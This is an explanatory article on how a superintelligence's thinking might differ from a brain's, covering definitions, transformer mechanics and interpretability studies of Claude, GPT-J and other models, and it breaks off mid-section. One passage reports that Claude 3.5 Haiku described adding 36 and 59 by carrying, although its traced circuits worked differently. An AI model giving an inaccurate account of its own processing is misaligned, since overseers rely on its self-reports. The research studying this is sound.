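# How a superintelligent system's thinking might differ from a human brain's, and which advantages would matter most

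## Brains, trained networks and superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. No superintelligence exists, so predictions about how one would think have to be based on the human brain, the artificial networks behind present AI systems, and the limits that physics and mathematics place on any computer.

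The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good expected an "intelligence explosion" in which each machine designs a better one.

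The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its present name and much of its vocabulary. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, social skills and general wisdom included. It could run on one computer, on many, or on cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community did not count, since they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".)

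Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, have since proposed a much more demanding definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform a whole research field, meaning tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because people with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Even at the low end, the experts would put in 100,000 person-years of work. A machine that was far better than every individual expert, but weaker than a large research field, would meet Good's and Bostrom's definitions but not this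 one.

### Neurons and their artificial counterparts

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes that strength, which is a large part of how a brain learns. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated that the brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 synapses each. He multiplied the total number of synapses by 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10^17 operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the retina and got 10^14. These two serious estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, which is a reason for caution about any claim that a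 given computer "equals" a brain.

Artificial networks began as a simplification of this picture. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). A modern artificial neuron is simpler than a cell in most respects. It multiplies each incoming number by a stored weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights, also called parameters, correspond roughly to synaptic strengths. Most such networks have no spikes or chemistry.

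### One sentence through a language model

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "She poured water from the jug into the glass until it was", software splits it into tokens, the units of text the model reads and writes. Tokens are on average a little shorter than a word. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The network also receives information about word order.

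The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, a layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at "was" the network computes a query, and from each vector up to and including that position it computes a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score s, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

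share of token j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s) over all the tokens)

Suppose "glass" scores 3, "until" 1 and "jug" 0, and the other tokens score low enough to ignore. The three shares are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network mixes the tokens' values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector at "was", which now carries some information about a glass being filled. Each layer runs many such attention operations in parallel, with different weights.

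The layer's other part is a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. The next layer then repeats the procedure with its own weights. The temporary numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Full" should get a high probability and "empty" a lower one, though changing one word earlier in the sentence could reverse that. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

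### Training and use

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the network processes a piece of real text and assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log p. If the next token is "full" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. A procedure called backpropagation works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, and the program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. Genewein and colleagues mention public text collections of three trillion tokens, which gives an idea of how often this process repeats.

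Pretraining rewards a network for matching what people wrote. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, scores the results of what the network produces. For example, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. No human needs to have written the solution, which is one reason to expect that a network trained on human text could surpass the people who wrote that text, at least where a reliable check exists.

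Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a model use more computation on an answer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however hard the question. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass for every token, and each pass can draw on all the steps before it. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to write the kinds of steps that tend to lead to correct answers.

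Once training ends, developers normally freeze the weights. A conversation changes the activations and fills up the context window, the text that the model can consult directly, but the weights stay the same unless someone trains the model again. Brains have no such division, because a person reading a page uses and alters the same synapses. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, or lasting learning from new experience during use, as a clear practical weakness of today's models.

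### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on problems that can be split into parts. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and thinks much better. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

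An example from *Superintelligence 5* shows the difference between a faster mind and a larger group. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can, with the possible exception of work that benefits from a variety of approaches, though a fast mind could try those one after another.

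Quality is the hardest of the three to measure because it has no obvious unit, but it may also matter most. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same name), Bostrom (2009) suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing speed and memory, but acknowledged that they are harder to predict.

Google DeepMind's yardstick does not distinguish between forms of superintelligence. A hundred thousand copies of an expert-level system, each working ten times as fast as a person, might meet it if they coordinated well, even if a human expert could have had every thought they had.

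Bostrom also claimed that any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology for the others, so the forms differ in what they can do directly but hardly at all in what they can eventually achieve. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks disagreed. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) argued that speed and quality are independent: faster processors had not by themselves made AI better, and the gains had come from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. This is a good objection to the view that speed simply turns into quality, but Bostrom's claim concerns a fast mind that spends its extra time on research, which produces better theories and algorithms. Bostrom does have to assume that enough research time leads to a better way of thinking, and nobody has shown that it always does.

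### What digital systems have over brains

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the advantages of digital minds into hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and adds a group of human handicaps. Bostrom's 2014 list, which appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, has five hardware and five software entries. Google DeepMind's 2026 list has six entries.

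| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom's 2014 list, from AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Serial speed | Faster elements and faster internal signals | Processing speed |
| More thinking at once | Parallel power | More computing elements | Part of processing speed |
| Memory | Grouped with parallel power | Storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation |
| Input and output | Communication between minds | Extra sensors | Entry of its own |
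| Copying | Yes | Yes | Yes, including memory state |
| Sharing what one copy learned | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | Sharing of experience and of learning signals |
| Common goals | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | Not listed |
| Redesigning the mind | Algorithms, modules, motivation | Editing, new modules and algorithms | Not listed |
| Freedom from human biases | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
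| Moving to other hardware | Hardware upgrades | Reconfigurable hardware | Entry of its own |

The lists are not independent, so their agreement on speed, memory, copying and sharing is weaker evidence than it may seem. Sotala cites several of Bostrom's earlier papers, and the DeepMind team cites Bostrom's book.

The last column has gaps mostly because Genewein and colleagues list only properties that grow with computing power. They treat self-improvement elsewhere, as one of the routes to superintelligence. Still, the shift in emphasis fits how the technology has changed. In 2012, Sotala could picture an AI that read its own design documents and that its designers had deliberately made easy to understand. Developers of present-day models understand the code but largely do not understand the billions of weights. Sotala anticipated this problem, noting that nearly all the advantages outside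 hardware and copying shrink if minds turn out to be hard to modify.

Some entries also have more evidence than others. Software can be copied exactly, and current models can take in several books in seconds. But perfect co-operation among copies is a conjecture, and so is the assumption that more bandwidth always helps. The DeepMind team reports an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that humans form deep abstractions because they can take in and give out so little information, and that a machine without this bottleneck may never need to form them. Training on human text seems to pass on at least some human abstractions, but the team thinks it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

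### Reasoning about a machine that nobody has built

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate from present systems. They multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. Ten more years at that pace would increase it by a factor of ten billion. This estimate doesn't show what kind of thinking the computing would support, and small errors in the yearly rates compound into very large ones over a decade.

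Extrapolation has also led to underestimates. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Developers now use it to train the largest networks. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network, working in parallel and able to handle ordinary language, and today's leading systems fit that description. He also thought its neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which today's systems don't use. He declined to guess what later machines, designed by other machines, would be like.

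The other way is to start from limits that no system can exceed. One is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner that no computer can run, and physics and logic set others. These limits hold for any architecture and rule out an all-knowing machine, but they are too high to reveal much about particular abilities. Genewein and colleagues concede that the limits they list do not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Limits on computing time also mislead because many describe the worst case, and approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

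The gap between the two approaches matters most if a superintelligence does not use today's architecture, and Genewein and colleagues list a paradigm change as one possible route to superintelligence. Claims about tokens, context windows and frozen weights would be the first to fail, since they describe the transformer and its current use. Claims about copying, pausing and moving a mind assume only that the mind is digital software, so they would hold under most redesigns. The DeepMind team notes, however, that analog hardware could in principle use less energy than digital, and a mind that depended on the physical quirks of one analog machine might be as hard to copy as a brain.

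## What happens inside a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's trained weights do, and they can now follow parts of some computations from input to output.

### Concepts as directions

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, holds its state at each position in the text as an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. On the usual account, each concept has its own direction in that space. Suppose h is the activation vector and d is a vector of length one in the direction for "rabbit". The dot product h · d (multiply the matching entries, then add up) gives the amount of "rabbit" in h. An artificial neuron computes this same kind of sum from its inputs, so later neurons can easily measure how much of a concept is present. A layer can write the concept into the vector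 by adding a multiple of d.

Only 4,096 directions in this space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, and a model needs many more concepts than that. It can fit them in if the directions overlap slightly. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 here. This overlap adds noise, because a neuron that detects "rabbit" also picks up a little of every other concept in the vector. If 100 other concepts are present at the same strength as "rabbit", their overlaps partly cancel and come to about 0.16, well below the signal of 1 from "rabbit" itself. With 10,000, they would come to about 1.6 and hide that signal. The method works because few concepts matter at any one point in a text.

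Researchers call this packing superposition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give it as a likely reason why a typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Studying a network one neuron at a time therefore explains little about how it works.

Whether brains also use superposition is an open question. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues point to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques that hint at a code of overlapping vectors. But Dehaene and Naccache also think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured dedicated cells for some jobs, such as large neurons with long axons that carry information between distant regions. A transformer has less need for such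 cells because every layer reads from and writes to the same vector.

### Tracing a computation

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Because its neurons are hard to interpret, they trained a stand-in for them made of 30 million units called features. Each feature is active only rarely and often matches something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5". The stand-in reproduces the model's activations only roughly, so for every prompt the researchers added error terms to make up the difference. They also copied the model's attention patterns without explaining them. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones, drop the weak links and group similar features together. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the remaining links for a single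 prompt.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Some shortcut reasoning ran alongside this. Because the graph describes the stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had merely memorised a sentence about Dallas.

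Many features also work across languages. The team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active for all three prompts. When the team replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. The team had to raise the new features to six times their normal strength, which took the model some way outside its ordinary operation.

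### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku got to 95 by doing two calculations in parallel, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit.

One route estimated the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other route computed only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed into what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer, 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

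The lookup-table feature turned up in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, gives a publication year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model also used the original feature in a table of astronomical measurements, to predict the minute at which an observation would end. It had therefore learned a piece of addition that it could use wherever a text called for it, though the researchers do not know how it recognises when to do so.

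The team then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for this longer conversation showed the same two routes as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever circuits training produces.

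The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human cognitive mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The addition example supports her only in part. The model has memorised single-digit sums, as many people have, and people also estimate. The school method describes what people do on paper. Researchers cannot yet trace a two-digit sum through the neurons of a brain, so nobody knows how different the model and the brain would look at the same level of detail.

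### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, the activations for a number a fit the following pattern:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry increases with the number, which gives a line. Each value of T adds a circle, and the number determines the position on it. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. C is a table of constants that places the whole pattern in activation space. Numbers are therefore an exception to the simple picture in which every concept is a single direction.

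The circle with T = 10 works like a clock with ten hours, so a number's position depends only on its last digit. Numbers are added by adding their angles. Each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 36 + 59 gives 342 degrees, the position of 95.

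Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix to add. They ran a sum, then ran it again with a different first number, replacing that number's activations with those the helix predicts for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the original answer's score by 7.2. Restoring the actual original activations raised it by 8.3, while using a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1. The helix's nine fitted terms therefore capture most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses when it adds.

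Kantamneni and Tegmark also worked out roughly where each step happens. Attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer, carry the helices for both numbers to the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers could not find the exact operation that combines the two helices, although they suspect the models use the identity cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). The helix also did worse than a general statistical summary of the same size on three of five other tasks, including division, so the models probably store information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

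The last-digit route in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks a lot like the ten-hour clock, but nobody has shown that the two are the same mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival study by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a definite algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one method among several, particularly in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

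Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that training produces circles, rather than a model that simply adds two lengths, because a small error in a length changes the answer and circles are more accurate. They compare this with people's preference for decimal digits, which also repeat every ten, over slide rules. Grid cells in the brain also form a repeating code, firing at regular intervals as an animal moves through a space.

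### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might improvise a rhyming line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

Instead, the attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. These features affected the words in between as well as the last one. They promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the phrase before "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line leading to "habit". They also planted a word of their choice at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases. The same intervention had no effect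 at any other position.

Rhyming takes far less planning than a mathematical proof, and the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the team could not tell whether the model had no plan or the stand-in had no feature for the planned word. Even so, the experiment refutes the common argument that a system trained to predict the next word cannot plan beyond it.

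### A global workspace

People are unaware of most of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives posture and breathing as examples, and contrasts them with a plan to go shopping, which a person can describe, control and reason about. Global workspace theory, which goes back to the psychologist Bernard Baars, holds that specialised processors for vision, language, movement and other functions work in parallel and largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The workspace has limited room, so contents compete to enter it.

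Dehaene and Naccache developed the neural version of the theory with the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. They argue that "ignition" is one sign that information has entered the workspace. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either flares up and spreads widely or dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness can have either effect.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something comparable in several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scientists usually treat information as conscious if a person can report it, so the team began with activations that the model could put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activation vector h in some layer would shift the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. It averages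 this over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in a final vector ÷ change in h)

Both changes are vectors, so J is a matrix. The researchers multiply h by J and convert the result into token scores the way the model normally does at the end of a forward pass. This gives them a ranked list of words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one context. The J-space is the part of an activation that a few of these word directions, normally at most 25, can reproduce.

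The lens revealed steps that the model never wrote down. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and in the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Intermediate reasoning that a model carries in its activations and does not write out is called latent reasoning.

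To test whether it matters which part of the activation a swap changes, the team built representations of the hidden concepts by another method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10–15% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on just 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. For this kind of reasoning, then, the J-space part accounted for most of the effect.

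Broadcasting, or making a concept available to many processes, was less reliable. If the model broadcasts a concept, swapping it for another should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled their strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for number words.

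Ordinary language use hardly depended on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers. With the widest range, performance fell almost to zero on two-step reasoning but hardly fell on multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then stored what the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

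Dehaene and Naccache read a draft and replied that ignition had not yet been demonstrated. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. A little over a third of the way through the network, they began to settle close to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but it happens from layer to layer within one pass, without the loops that sustain activity in a brain. Dehaene and Naccache call the lack of such loops a key difference, but note that a model may partly make up for it by having many layers and by taking each new token back in as input.

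The J-space holds about 25 active word directions at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But many of the 25 describe the same thing. When the model was given lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words showed up in the lens at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

In the same commentary, Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of the model's representations have a privileged role, but they are not yet convinced that these form one connected workspace. The model might instead have many separate representations that each become available in their own way. The lens picks out directions with large effects on later output, so one would expect those directions to have wide influence. It also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and it counts "dog" and "DOG" as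 two concepts. The original theory describes a workspace that connects specialised modules, and nobody has shown that these models contain such modules.

These are good reasons to question the name "global workspace", but they don't undermine the swap results. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those findings are not limited to Anthropic's models. *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

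### How well each kind of mind knows itself

People also misdescribe how they think. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported on shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory because they have no access to the real cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it described the school method. Dehaene and Naccache cite later research on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that experimenters have switched the option they chose. They think genuine human introspection exists but is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought.

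The J-space may mark a similar limit in language models. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A model might therefore be able to report the intermediate result 42 without having access to how it computed it. Most people likewise know the answer to six times seven without being aware of how they retrieve it.

Concept injection is a more direct test. A researcher adds a concept's direction to a model's activations, tells the model that someone may have planted a thought, and asks what it detects. The researcher knows the right answer, which is rarely true of introspection in people. Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test from earlier work on introspection in models. When they injected "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named lightning only when its report was due. In one series the model named the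 injected concept in 54% of cases. The rate fell to 9% when the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content, but did not fall when they switched off random heads. The reports therefore depend on the internal state they describe, unlike the shoppers' explanations.

The 54% overstates what the model can do unaided. In the version that Gurnee and colleagues describe, they began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought, not notice that there was one. When nothing was injected, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word had already appeared in the lens while the model read the question, so the answer was not pure invention.

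Removing J-space content made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical. It had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of how another person felt while waiting for bad news. The removal seems to affect writing about experience in general, so the result gives little reason to treat Claude's self-descriptions as observations of a real inner state.

People cannot inspect their own synapses to check their explanations of their own thinking, but a system with access to its own activations could in principle run interpretability tools on itself and correct its explanations. The benefit would depend on how much of its computation those tools can explain.

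### How much the methods leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, they estimate that they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their method takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a model attends to one word and not another. In the example of opposites, a crucial step from "opposite" to "large" seems to have depended on these unexplained attention patterns.

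The Jacobian lens covers even less, since the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer, and the readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Variation is a poor measure of importance, because much of the remainder appears to deal with grammar and bookkeeping. But the remainder also includes whatever lets the model continue a Spanish passage in Spanish after researchers overwrite the language's name, and the lens does not show how that works.

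Two-digit addition in GPT-J is among the best-understood computations in any language model. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to its most important neurons with values from formulas they had fitted, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

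## Whether machines become less human-like as they improve

Tracing how a network computes one sum takes too much work for researchers to compare hundreds of models with people this way. They can do so with cruder measures, which score how closely each model matches human readers or the brains of people and monkeys. This score may rise or fall as models improve. If it keeps falling, human psychology will be a poor guide to a superintelligence.

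### Two measures of resemblance

People read a word faster when they expect it. For a language model, the pretraining penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word, measures how unexpected the word was and is called its surprisal. If a model's expectations resemble a reader's, the reader should slow down where surprisal is high. Researchers time people on each word, with an eye tracker or by having them press a key to reveal the next word, and fit a formula to the times. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used a typical one:

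time on a word ≈ a + b × surprisal + (terms for the word's length and frequency, and for the two words before it)

They then fitted the formula again without the word's surprisal. The more this worsens the fit, the more the model's expectations explain about reading. A model can score badly because it predicts text either worse or better than people do.

The other measure compares activations with brain recordings. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In one set of scans, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. Merlin and Toneva ran the same text through a language model and, for each point in the brain, fitted a weighted sum of the model's activations to the recorded signal. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual signals on a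 part of the chapter that they had not used for fitting. A high score means that the model's activations and the brain's activity carry some of the same information about a text, though the two may process it differently.

### Reading

In early studies, language models that predicted the next word better also explained reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models found the reverse. Oh and Linzen reproduced both trends in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) by testing a wide range of models on two sets of reading data, one from articles and short stories and the other from newspaper editorials. In both sets, the models' fit to reading times improved with prediction accuracy up to a point and then got worse. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that large models' possible exposure to the test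 texts during training does not explain the decline. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding from reading times to brain scans.

Oh and Linzen argue that large models now predict text much better than human readers can, because they have stronger long-term and short-term memory.

The sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" illustrates a difference in long-term memory. Many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it, while a large model has probably learned it from its training text. In one analysis of reading times, models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and the gap was wider for larger models. Models trained on less text fit reading times better. Researchers also trained models on biology and physics textbooks. A moderate amount of this text improved the fit to readers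 who knew the subject, but too much made it worse.

Nothing in a transformer's context window fades with time, as human short-term memory does. When a passage appears twice, models give the words of the repeat probabilities close to one. People read the repeat faster too, but the speedup is much smaller than it would be if they remembered the passage word for word. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", people slow down at "ate" because they have trouble working out which animal did the eating, but the models' surprisal does not reflect this slowdown. In "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb, models predict only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep several readings of a sentence open at once. In most of the experiments that Oh and Linzen cite, limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times.

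Oh and Linzen call this evidence observational and preliminary. Most of the reading data come from ordinary texts, so nobody controlled what the readers already knew or how much they had to remember.

The two kinds of memory also have different implications for how alien a machine's thinking is. A reader who knew where Elvis was born would expect "Tupelo" too, so a model that expects it differs from the average reader much as a well-informed person does. Knowing more facts would not help anyone with the nested sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, so that sentence is better evidence that models process language differently from people.

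Reading times are also a narrow test. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble those of n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of words occur. It also cites evidence that word frequency alone explains much of the link between surprisal and reading time. Few people would say that a table of word counts thinks more like a person than a large language model does, so part of the decline may come from how little of a reader's thinking shows up in the time spent on each word.

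### Vision

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much like neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. More accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better, so neuroscientists hoped that progress in AI would also produce better models of the brain. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that this link between accuracy and neural prediction no longer holds on three benchmarks.

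Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, compares artificial neural networks with recordings from monkey neurons. The fit improved with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, up to about 70%. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and the best fits among more accurate networks were worse.

The second benchmark uses recordings from monkeys that looked at different points in the same picture, which let researchers map which parts drove the neurons. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people on ImageNet, matched the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. An earlier study with recordings of this kind, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), found that a network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons' activity as well as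 one with 84.9%. The study tested 135 networks, but its recordings came from only two monkeys, each of which saw 14 pictures.

The third benchmark compares the parts of a picture that people and networks use to recognise an object. In an online game, players highlighted the parts they thought mattered, and the researchers compared the highlighted areas with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to withstand deliberately misleading images matched the players best, capturing about half of the variation in their highlighting. The match was much weaker for more accurate networks, which had begun to rely on background textures and even on labels in the picture.

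Linsley, Feng and Serre also looked for design choices that could explain why some networks fit neural data better than others. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data fit better. Among the more accurate ones, size, depth, training data and type of architecture made no clear difference.

A network can become more accurate without becoming less human-like. The same research group trained networks to label pictures correctly while relying on the regions that people had highlighted. In the 2023 study, six networks trained this way predicted the monkey neurons' responses better than any of the others, and the group reports that the method does not reduce accuracy. The divergence therefore seems to come mainly from what training rewards. Ordinary training rewards any clue that leads to the right label, such as a watermark, which can help in one collection of photographs without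 improving the network's vision in general.

### Inside the larger models

Kuribayashi and colleagues think the reading-time studies underestimated large models by looking only at the final layer. They converted the activations in each inner layer directly into next-word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They did this for 21 open models with up to 66 billion parameters and compared the results with human reading times and brain-wave recordings.

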